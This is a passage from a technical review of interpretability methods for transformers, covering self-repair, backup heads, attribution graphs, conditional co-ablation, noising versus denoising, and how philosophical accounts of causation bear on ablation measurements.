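The softmax inside an attention head causes another kind of underestimate. A head computes a score for each position, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. If a head chooses between two positions and one score is 6 higher than the other, the favored position has a weight of 0.998, and a small change in its score hardly affects that weight. The gradient estimate for lowering the score by 8 is therefore a drop of only 0.02 in the weight, but the actual drop is 0.88. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the replaced scores and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In Pythia-12B, this fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components on the Barcelona prompt.

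In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe attention self-repair, in which the softmax in an attention head compensates for an ablation. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we ablate the attention score of the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if we ablate the scores of both the first and second positions. Unlike repair by backup heads, this happens within a single head, before any later component can respond. It makes the head's attention scores look unimportant, along with the earlier components that determine them.

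The gradient fails in the same way. Let xⱼ be the attention score of position j, sⱼ its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Then

∂Y/∂xⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ),

where the sum runs over the other positions. Raising one score gives weight to its position and takes it from the others. If the other positions contribute equally, the gain cancels the loss and the gradient is zero, even though each weight matters. In the example, every term in the sum is zero, because the two duplicates have equal g and the third position has no weight.

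Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad, an example from the causal theorist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers fire and either shot would kill the prisoner, stopping one soldier doesn't save him, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible. To estimate the effect of changing several scores together, they recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights, but only in the backward pass. Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0. The third position then has a weight of 0.009, and the gradient for the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the third weight rises to 0.063 and the same calculation gives 0.030. Dividing by the temperature, as the exact derivative of the flattened softmax requires, would halve that.

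To see whether attention self-repair occurs in real models, Edin and colleagues examined the most influential 1 percent of attention weights. They kept the cases where a head gave at least two positions more than 1 percent of its attention and where those positions had nearly equal effects on the output. An average input contained between 65 and 1,200 such cases, depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. But the thresholds are arbitrary, chosen only to get a countable set for plotting, and the selected cases are ones where their theory predicts the effect. The experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much of a model's behavior depends on it.

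Their full method also treats the normalisation scale as a constant in the backward pass, so the scores leave out the repair that comes from a shrinking divisor. A third change, unrelated to self-repair, corrects double counting by halving the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. For example, if the input is 3, a query is 4 times the input and a key is 5 times the input, the product of the query and key is 180. Removing the input reduces the product by 180, but the uncorrected gradient estimates a reduction of 360.

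On a benchmark of how well the selected connections between components reproduce a model's behavior, the method scored 2.13 on average, compared with 0.93 for standard attribution patching of connections and 1.56 for the best competitor with results on every task. For three combinations of model and task, the benchmark also includes exact patching, which replaces one connection at a time and measures the actual effect. Exact patching scored slightly higher than the method on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 2.24) but lower on both tasks in Qwen-2.5 (1.21 against 2.02 and 0.85 against 2.47). Estimating joint effects can therefore identify a circuit better than measuring single effects exactly. On a second metric, which discards the signs of the scores, the method was only about as good as its closest competitor.

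The softmax correction probably contributed little to these gains. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn, using a test that needs less compute and scores input words by how far the prediction falls without them. On yes/no questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the constant normalisation scale. On some other datasets and models, removing the softmax correction raised the score.

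They also question whether the joint effect is always the right target. Their correction assumes that any disturbance reaches all the interacting scores. If a component affects only one of two duplicate positions, it has little effect on the output by itself, and the corrected gradient exaggerates that effect.

### Rankings that reverse

Redundancy can also push gradient scores too high. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers with four heads per layer to reverse or sort sequences of 3 to 7 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 8 to 11. For each of the 20 components (heads and MLP layers), Ye compared the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's weights with the drop in accuracy after ablating it. This gradient score is not attribution patching, because it isn't multiplied by a change in the component's output.

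On reversal, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. On sorting, the correlation averaged 0.27 over ten training runs and was −0.18 in one of them. Components with small gradients and large ablation effects, which Ye calls hidden heroes, were most common in the last layer. Those with large gradients and small ablation effects, which Ye calls gradient bloats, were concentrated in the second layer. Ye then ablated the top two components of each kind together.

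| Task | Rank correlation | Accuracy lost without two heroes | Accuracy lost without two bloats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 36.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 13.9 points | 25.4 points |

On sorting, removing the supposedly overrated components did more damage than removing the underrated ones, which Ye explains by redundancy in the second layer. In a further test on sorting, ablating a single bloat reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while ablating the bloats together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the individual results, but the joint loss should be compared with the sum of the individual losses. If the joint test removed two components, that sum would be 6.2 points and the ratio about seven. With more components, the ratio would be smaller.

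The results also vary a lot between training runs. In two runs, removing the bloats together reduced accuracy to zero, although removing them individually had almost no effect in one run and lowered accuracy by under 3 points in the other. In another run, removing one bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and removing them together lowered it by 14, which is less than two individual drops combined.

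Ye's bloats resemble component A in the switch network. The gradient measures the response to a change too small to bring in a replacement. A full ablation does bring one in, so ablating one component has little effect, and only a joint ablation shows the size of the loss. But Ye did not check whether any component changed its output after an ablation. Accuracy required the whole sequence to be right, so the same pattern could appear without any repair if the model had enough margin to lose either of two components but not both. The layer pattern may also have a simpler cause. In the sorting models, the average gradient was about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, which would raise early components in the ranking whether or not they are redundant. Ye has not yet tested pretrained models such as GPT-2.

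### What an attribution graph holds fixed

A gradient score gives one number per component, while an attribution graph also shows the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Only a small fraction of its units, called features, are active at any time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic.

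The graph for a prompt has nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt. This makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so the edge between them is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight. The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

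Freezing the normalisation scales rules out repair by rescaling, and freezing the attention patterns rules out much more. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads and the negative heads both respond to the loss of the name movers partly by changing how much they attend to "Mary", which they can't do when the patterns are frozen. Attention heads also have no nodes in the graph, because each edge sums the contributions of all the heads that carry information between its two ends. In a graph of the indirect object task, the positive contributions of the name movers and backup heads would largely merge with the negative heads' contributions into one net influence of "Mary" on the answer.

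Ameisen and colleagues consider it a major limitation that attribution graphs leave out attention mechanisms. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. They report many cases in which this omission makes the graph essentially useless.

### The toy networks as graphs

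Suppose the transcoder learns one feature for A and one for C. In the erasure network, both are active on the intact run. A has an edge of +1.0 to the answer and supplies all the input to C, which has an edge of −0.7 to the answer. The two paths from A add up to 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, which matches the ablation effect. Erasure appears in the graph as a negative path.

In the backup network, C is inactive in the intact run, so it gets no node in the graph, and A's only path to the output is its direct edge of +1.0. Ablating A lowers the output by only 0.3, because C makes up the other 0.7. The software package *circuit-tracer* has the same restriction, since it builds attribution graphs only from features with non-zero activation, input tokens, error nodes and outputs.

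Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which inactive features matter. Features that represent a familiar person or a question with a known answer suppress the model's "can't answer" features. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and the graph omits them. Removing the features for Jordan could make the "can't answer" features active, much as a backup becomes active, but they would push the model away from the answer instead of restoring it. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest searching for features that become active after a single ablation, but they had not developed this into a method.

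The signed sum for the erasure network also depends on how well the transcoder reproduces C. Any part of C's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into an error node, which has no incoming edges. If it reproduced none of C's output, the graph would contain an unexplained −0.7 and a single path of +1.0 from A, as if nothing had cancelled A's output. The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for an 18-layer research model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

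The transcoder could also merge the two features. If C always cancels 70 percent of A, a single cross-layer feature could write +1.0 in A's layer and −0.7 in C's. The graph would then have one edge of +0.3, which is the right total effect but hides the erasure. Ameisen and colleagues saw similar merging when several layers amplify the same signal. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder combined these into features in the first layer.

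### Influence scores without signs

Most graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes and remove the less influential ones. They convert every edge to its absolute value, then rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of all lengths is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A node's score is its total influence on the outputs, weighted by the probability of each output. The absolute values remove the cancellation that the signed paths recorded.

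If we add to the erasure network an input B that contributes 0.3 to the answer and that nothing opposes, ablating either A or B lowers the output by 0.3. The absolute values of the edges into the answer are 1.0 from A, 0.7 from C and 0.3 from B, or 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 when rescaled to sum to 1. A's score is 0.50 directly plus 0.35 through C, or 0.85, and B's is 0.15. A therefore scores more than five times as high as B, although their total effects are equal.

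The paper mentions the alternative of setting negative edges to zero. In the example, A would score 0.77, B 0.23, and C zero, so pruning would remove the erasing feature. Using absolute values lets a strong suppressor rank highly. Pruning only decides which nodes to display, and the remaining edges keep their signs, so a reader of the graph can still see the cancellation. But the influence scores can't be read as expected ablation effects.

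### Interventions that hold later features in place

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model, using a method they call constrained patching. Within a chosen range of layers, they replace the MLP outputs with precomputed values in which only the chosen features differ from the intact run. The MLP layers after that range run as usual and can respond to the change. The researchers hold the attention patterns at their intact values throughout.

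Repair can occur only if the range ends before C. C can then respond to the loss of A, and the final output falls by 0.3 in both toy networks. If the range includes C, C keeps its intact output and the final output falls by 1.0.

| Measure of A's effect | Erasure network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of signed paths in the graph | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ablation, everything free to respond | 0.3 | 0.3 |
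| Constrained patching, range ends before C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Constrained patching, range includes C | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In several experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end points and kept the one that lowered the answer's logit most. In both toy networks, this rule would select the range that prevents repair. When later features pass a signal on, the rule tends to select a range that leaves them out, because holding them fixed blocks part of the signal's effect. For example, when the model completes an acronym with "DAG", features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through later features that promote the answer. Ameisen and colleagues expected changing the "Analytics" features to have less effect once the range covered those later features.

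They offer a second procedure, iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range so that each can respond to earlier changes. It captures more of the knock-on effects, but errors build up because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features.

Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's prediction, so the researchers had to set them to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of the underlying mechanisms. Self-repair could be another reason, since if later layers compensate for the zeroed features, changing the prediction would take a stronger intervention. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

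The most direct evidence on repair among features comes from a test in which researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how downstream features changed. They ran the test partly because inactive components might correct for the ablation and weaken its effects. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes. Relatively few pairs of features had a large influence score but no measured effect, as pairs with complete repair would, so complete repair of one feature's influence on another was uncommon under these conditions.

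The test could have missed a good deal of partial repair, since a correlation can't detect repair that shrinks every effect by the same proportion. It also used the absolute value of each change, so a downstream feature that became stronger after the ablation counted the same as one that became weaker. Part of the agreement follows from the design, because once the attention patterns are frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another nearly has to match the edge between them. Finally, the researchers divided each change by the feature's activation in the intact run, which is impossible for a feature that started at zero, so the comparison would have left out any backup that switched on after an ablation.

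## How can components that single ablations miss be found?

Attribution and single ablation both tend to rank backup heads low. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small because they already knew which three heads to ablate together. Without that knowledge, a researcher would have to search through combinations of the model's 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

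### Why testing one component at a time can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in every test of a single component in the intact model. Their proof uses a small constructed example. Let q be 1 when the main heads are working and 0 when an experimenter ablates them. A backup B and an irrelevant component N both have an activation of 1, and the answer's logit is

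logit = q + (1 − q) × B.

N does not appear in the formula. B does, but while q is 1 the formula multiplies it by zero.

| | Backup B | Irrelevant N |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact run | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the logit in the intact run | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when ablated alone | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when ablated after the main heads | 1 | 0 |

Any score calculated only from the intact model's activations, gradients and single ablations must be the same for B and N. The example is extreme, since the backups in GPT-2 small already contribute a little in the intact run. The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time. Comparing components, such as by checking which heads are active on the same prompts as the name movers, can still give useful evidence.

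### Ablating each candidate twice

Gong and colleagues propose a method called conditional co-ablation. It starts from a primary set S, the components already known to do the job. The experimenter ablates every other component u once in the intact model and once with S ablated, then ranks the components by how much the effect has grown:

growth(u) = E(effect of u with S ablated) − E(effect of u in the intact model).

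Here an effect is the list of changes in the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. E is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact run, averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no effect, and the method can be used without knowing the right answer.

The toy networks from the first section show which components score highly. For simplicity, E here is the square of the change in the answer's logit. In the backup network, ablating C while A is present changes nothing, but with A ablated it lowers the output from 0.7 to 0, so the growth is 0.49 − 0 = 0.49. In the erasure network, ablating C while A is present raises the output from 0.3 to 1.0, but with A ablated it changes nothing, so the growth is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49.

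The method therefore finds backups but puts erasing components at the bottom of the list. In GPT-2 small, it would probably miss the repair that comes from the negative name movers, which matter less once the name movers are removed. Looking at the bottom of the list is not a reliable way to find erasers, because a component that merely relied on the primary set would also have a smaller effect once that set was removed.

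The growth also depends on interactions between components. The interaction of two components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. In the backup network, ablating A has an effect of 0.3, ablating C has no effect, and ablating both has an effect of 1.0, so the interaction is 0.7. This equals the rise in C's effect, from 0 to 0.7, when A is ablated.

Some interactions appear only among three or more components. Suppose the output is 1 as long as at least one of the heads A₁, A₂ and B is working. Ablating any one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but ablating all three lowers the output to 0. Gong and colleagues show that, for any primary set,

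effect of u with S ablated − effect of u in the intact model = Σ I(u, R),

where the sum runs over all non-empty subsets R of S, and I(u, R) is the interaction of u with the members of R. For head B in this example, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1. The method gets the total without measuring the separate terms, so it can't show which primary head a candidate backs up, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

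The method runs the prompts twice for each candidate. For GPT-2 small, with three name movers and 141 other heads, it takes 283 runs in addition to the intact one. Measuring every pairwise interaction between a candidate and a name mover would take 567 runs and still omit larger groups. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, the whole scan took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

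### Recovering the known backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues gave it the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
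| AtP* with GradDrop, the best single-head score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the AtP* score | 0.938 |
| Activity that tracks the name movers in the intact run | 0.93 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the margin | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a gradient score does almost as well when the experimenter subtracts its value in the intact model. The score based on shared activity needs no ablation, which confirms that the proof does not rule out comparisons between heads. Growth in direct contribution does best, but the experimenter must know the two competing names to use it, and Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups with a similar measure.

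A high ROC-AUC can hide errors at the top of a list when only 8 of 141 heads count as correct. The top eight heads by growth include four documented backups, and the top twenty include six. Some of the others may also be backups, because the documented list came from an arbitrary threshold. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablating the name movers. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact run. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five heads were already on the documented list.

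The result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these as the primary sets, the ROC-AUC on new prompts averaged about 0.40, worse than guessing.

Next, they ablated the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs, which reduced the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 ± 0.37 (spread across prompt samples). The chosen heads carry part of the repair, but the size of the loss doesn't reliably show whether they are the right ones, because freezing the top eight heads by AtP* reduced the margin by 1.36 even though none of them is a documented backup.

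### Completing the circuit

Backups also matter for testing circuits. If a circuit explains the model fully, it should lose about as much as the model when an experimenter removes the same heads from both. Let r(M) be the fall in the margin when the name movers are ablated in the full model, and r(C) the fall when only the circuit's heads are active and all others are held at their averages. Gong and colleagues define incompleteness as

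incompleteness = |r(M) − r(C)|.

The circuit without its backups scored 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the largest growth reduced this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it to 0.50. The documented circuit, with its own backups, scored 0.30.

This measure reflects only whether the average loss is the right size. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after ablation, without subtracting their intact effects, gave an even lower score of 0.18, though only one of them was a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore also ablated the name movers together with either the selected heads or the documented backups, and compared the results. The two margins differed by 0.99 logits on average, against 1.24 when the selected heads were random. That difference is large for a model whose intact margin is 2.57, although they describe the match as close. The output probabilities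 as a whole matched better, with a difference about a third of that for random heads.

### Evidence from other circuits

Outside the name mover circuit, there is no documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues compared how heads rank by growth with how they rank by the loss from freezing each one. The two rankings agreed in 11 of the 12 tests described earlier, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of +0.123. The average was about +0.20 for name movers, +0.19 for induction heads, +0.07 for S-inhibition heads and +0.03 for heads that detect repeated words. Growth is therefore a weak guide to which head does the repair in these other cases.

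They also ablated the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by growth in each of eight other models. In all eight, this did more damage than ablating the four induction heads and ten random heads. But choosing the ten by AtP* did slightly more damage on average, and growth did more damage than AtP* in only five of the eight models. Any method that picks important heads would also do well on this test, whether or not those heads are backups.

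The analyst has to supply the primary set in every experiment. The set does not have to be complete, since a single name mover gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

### Components that are redundant all the time

In some redundant pairs, both components are active in the intact run, though either alone would be enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an OR gate and compare two kinds of intervention. Noising, or resample ablation, runs the model on the normal prompt and replaces a component's output with its value on an altered prompt. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and restores the component's output from the normal prompt.

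Their toy model has two heads that feed one later unit. Each head writes 1, except in the additive case, where one writes 1.5. The table gives the unit's output and the change caused by intervening on one head.

| Type of gate | Both heads | One head | Neither | Change from noising | Change from denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

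Noising one head at a time misses OR gates, and denoising one head at a time misses AND gates. A search that removes heads one after another finds only one of the two heads in an OR gate. It discards the first head it tests because removing it changes nothing, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it, so the result depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues run both interventions and label a connection OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising finds it, and additive if both do.

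In GPT-2 small, the connections labelled OR nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. However, the two circuits reproduced the model's behavior about equally well when each was kept on its own. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If one search keeps far more than the other, additive connections are mislabelled as AND or OR.

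Denoising finds some dormant backups but not all. It would find B in the constructed example, where B's influence changes but its output never does. It would miss C in the backup network. C writes nothing in the intact run, so restoring its output from that run has no effect.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two interventions differ by an exact amount:

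noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the normal prompt or the altered one. In GPT-2 small, on 1,000 pairs of prompts with different names, restoring name mover 9.9 alone in the altered run raised the margin by 2.58, the most of any head. Replacing it alone in the normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth. The interaction is −2.28, so the rest of the model makes up for most of this head's effect when it is missing.

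Denoising also ranks four of the backups between 4th and 12th, while noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. But denoising ranks only one of the nine early heads that detect and track repeated words in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine there. Those heads help only if later heads can use their signal, and on the altered prompt the later heads have no repeated name to use.

The choice of altered prompt affects how closely the two rankings agree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rank correlation across all heads was 0.92. When they used unrelated names, it fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They prove that the interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, so a researcher who uses very similar prompts may see little sign of redundancy.

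Their results also show that some backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers, while others are weak name movers all along. They replaced all three name movers and measured how much each backup head's own effect changed. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which behave most like name movers, had about the same effect as before. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These two heads account for about four fifths of the combined growth in the eight backup heads' effects.

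Gong and colleagues found average growth across the eight heads, but an average can hide such differences. They also zeroed the heads instead of resampling them and used other prompts, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Head 11.2 shows a weakness of any score that ignores sign. After the ablation, it supports the answer instead of harming it, but its effect on the margin is smaller in magnitude.

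### A practical procedure

A researcher who suspects self-repair can start by choosing the primary set with direct logit attribution. Single ablation is a poor way to choose it, as the rank of head 9.9 shows. For components that only prepare information for later layers, the researcher needs other evidence of what they do.

The next step is to ablate the suspected group together and compare the drop in logits with the sum of the individual drops. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied prompts in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one already given. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered performance by 0.37 logits and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum. The comparison should use logits because accuracy can drop abruptly once the margin reaches zero.

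A joint loss smaller than the sum usually means that one component relies on the other, as with MLP layers 0 and 1, where the interaction was −0.29. Larger ablations don't always do more damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help while the circuit is working but push toward the wrong name once it is ablated.

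The researcher can then find unknown backups by scanning the remaining components with and without the primary set. Zero ablation is the weakest choice for this step. Gong and colleagues got a ROC-AUC of 0.941 with zero ablation, 0.961 with resample ablation and 0.974 with mean ablation. Freezing every normalisation scale at its intact value raised the zero-ablation result to 0.983.

Finally, the researcher can ablate the primary set and freeze the suspected repairers at their intact outputs. Random heads from the same layers make a useful control. A second scan, using a wrong primary set whose ablation does similar damage, is another. If the same candidates rank highest in that scan, the ranking reflects the disturbance rather than the loss of the original primary heads.

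## Which measure better describes what the network does?

In GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads contribute 2.52 logits to a margin of 2.57, but zeroing their outputs lowers the margin by only 0.28. Both figures are accurate and come from the same model and prompts. How much these heads matter therefore depends on whether "matter" refers to their contribution or to the effect of removing them.

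### The arguments for ablation and attribution

The argument for ablation is that changing a head tests whether the answer depends on it, which can't be learned just by reading that the head's output points toward an answer. A component whose removal harms the model seems important almost by definition. McGrath and colleagues note that ablation resembles standard methods in neuroscience and that Leavitt and Morcos suggested it in 2020 as a gold standard of evidence in interpretability.

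When the main heads are ablated, the backups write more and the suppressors write less, so the ablated run is a run of a different network. McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by total effect doesn't fully reflect the structure of the intact network. They also think more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, in which case small effects would be most misleading for the components that matter most. They are somewhat reassured that repair is usually incomplete, so ablation still leaves some signal. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that ablation studies try to establish whether a model uses a concept and do not characterize how it uses it.

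Attribution describes what happened in a particular run, because the contributions come from the model's activations in that run and add up to the logit it produced. But later layers may cancel a component's contribution. McGrath and colleagues argue that if a later layer is bound to undo part of what an earlier one wrote, we cannot interpret the earlier layer's output from its direct effect alone.

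Rushing and Nanda see no obvious way to choose. They ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if the network fully repairs the loss when the head is removed. They conclude that the head's "true effect" is unclear. One response is that the two measures suit different questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a counterfactual query as a question about how the output would have differed under another intervention, given what was observed. Ablation fits that description. Attribution seems to concern only what happened, but the contrast is less sharp than it sounds because the direct effect is also the result of an intervention.

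Gong and colleagues treat a component's importance as dependent on which other components remain in the network. In the toy backup network, removing A lowers the output by 0.3 if C is present and by 1.0 if C is gone. Removing C has no effect while A is present but lowers the output by 0.7 once A is gone. They distinguish components that already matter in the intact model, those that matter after the main heads are gone, and those that come to matter more because the main heads are gone.

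This is correct but doesn't settle which condition to use. The intact network deserves special weight because it produces the answers people want explained.

### The backup assassin

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's 1973 theory, which starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference. When two events have both happened, the later event causally depends on the earlier one if it would not have happened without it. Ablating a single component tests for this kind of dependence.

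In the standard problem case, two assassins aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B sees this and doesn't fire. The death doesn't depend on A's shot, because B would otherwise have killed the dictator, but A's shot plainly caused it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. A is like a name mover head, and B is like a dormant backup head.

Lewis answered that one event causes another if a chain of dependences links them, even when the last event doesn't depend directly on the first. The bullet in mid-flight depends on A having taken aim, and the death depends on that bullet, because by then B has already decided not to shoot. By this definition A caused the death and B did not, since no such chain links B to it.

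In a transformer, the head's output in the final residual stream corresponds to the bullet in flight. The backup heads have already run by then, so if an experimenter subtracts the output there, nothing can replace it, and the logit falls by the head's full direct effect. Lewis's chain therefore gives the same calculation as direct logit attribution, apart from the change in the normalisation scale.

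Lewis later revised his 1973 theory because of doubts about how it handled pre-emption. He begins *Causation as Influence* (2004) by calling it obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails.

### Holding the backup at its actual value

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after an ablation. They suggest that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event, may help to answer this. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives three conditions. Stated for a component X and an event in the output, they are:

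1. X had its actual value, and the event happened.
2. There is some set W of other variables such that changing X, while holding W at its actual values, prevents the event.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary test of whether the event would have happened without X. In his main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the ordinary test doesn't count her throw as a cause. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever actual facts we hold fixed, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when we remove his throw.

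The backup network works the same way. Suppose the answer competes with a rival whose logit is 0.5. In the intact run, the answer's logit is 1.0 and it wins. If the experimenter removes A and C responds, the answer's logit is 0.7 and it still wins, so the ordinary test finds no cause. But C wrote nothing in the intact run. If the experimenter removes A and holds C at zero, the answer's logit is 0 and it loses, so A caused the win. C did not cause it, at least if C can only output 0 or 0.7, because an output of 0.7 would only have helped the answer.

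Researchers do this when they freeze later components. The two standard measures are the extreme choices of W, because an ablation holds nothing fixed and the direct effect holds everything else fixed. Gong and colleagues chose a W between these when they ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their intact outputs. The table shows what happened to the margin of 2.57.

| What stays at its intact value | Fall in the margin | Margin left |
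|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ablation) | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| The eight documented backups | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| Everything except the name movers (direct effect) | 2.52 | 0.05 |

Halpern's definition applies to events that either happen or don't, so these averages can only illustrate it. If the event is a margin above 1, both the ordinary test and the test with the eight backups frozen fail. The margin falls below 1 only in the last row, which makes the name movers, or some smaller group of them, a cause. If the threshold were 2, the test with the backups frozen would succeed.

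Intermediate choices of W can reveal causes that both standard measures miss. Suppose an early head writes a signal that a main head needs, and a backup takes over completely when the main head stops contributing. The early head has no direct effect on the answer, and ablating it leaves the answer unchanged. But ablating it while freezing only the backup makes the answer worse. The right W is hard to find because there are so many possible sets. For name mover 9.9, only components after layer 9's attention heads can respond, but the 24 heads of the last two layers alone allow about 16.8 million choices of W.

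One objection to freezing is that it creates a state the network would never reach by itself. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defends the practice on the grounds that holding other variables fixed keeps the imagined situation as close as possible to the actual one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causality is "right" and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

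*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the definition and calls the frozen variables "witnesses". *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses it rather than earlier versions to find causes of a neural network's predictions, because this version avoids known problems with pre-emption and is less complex to compute.

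### Where freezing gives too much credit

Halpern discusses a case that closely resembles erasure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the bodyguard added the antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under the definition. Halpern reports that this seems unreasonable, because the bodyguard only neutralized a threat that he had caused.

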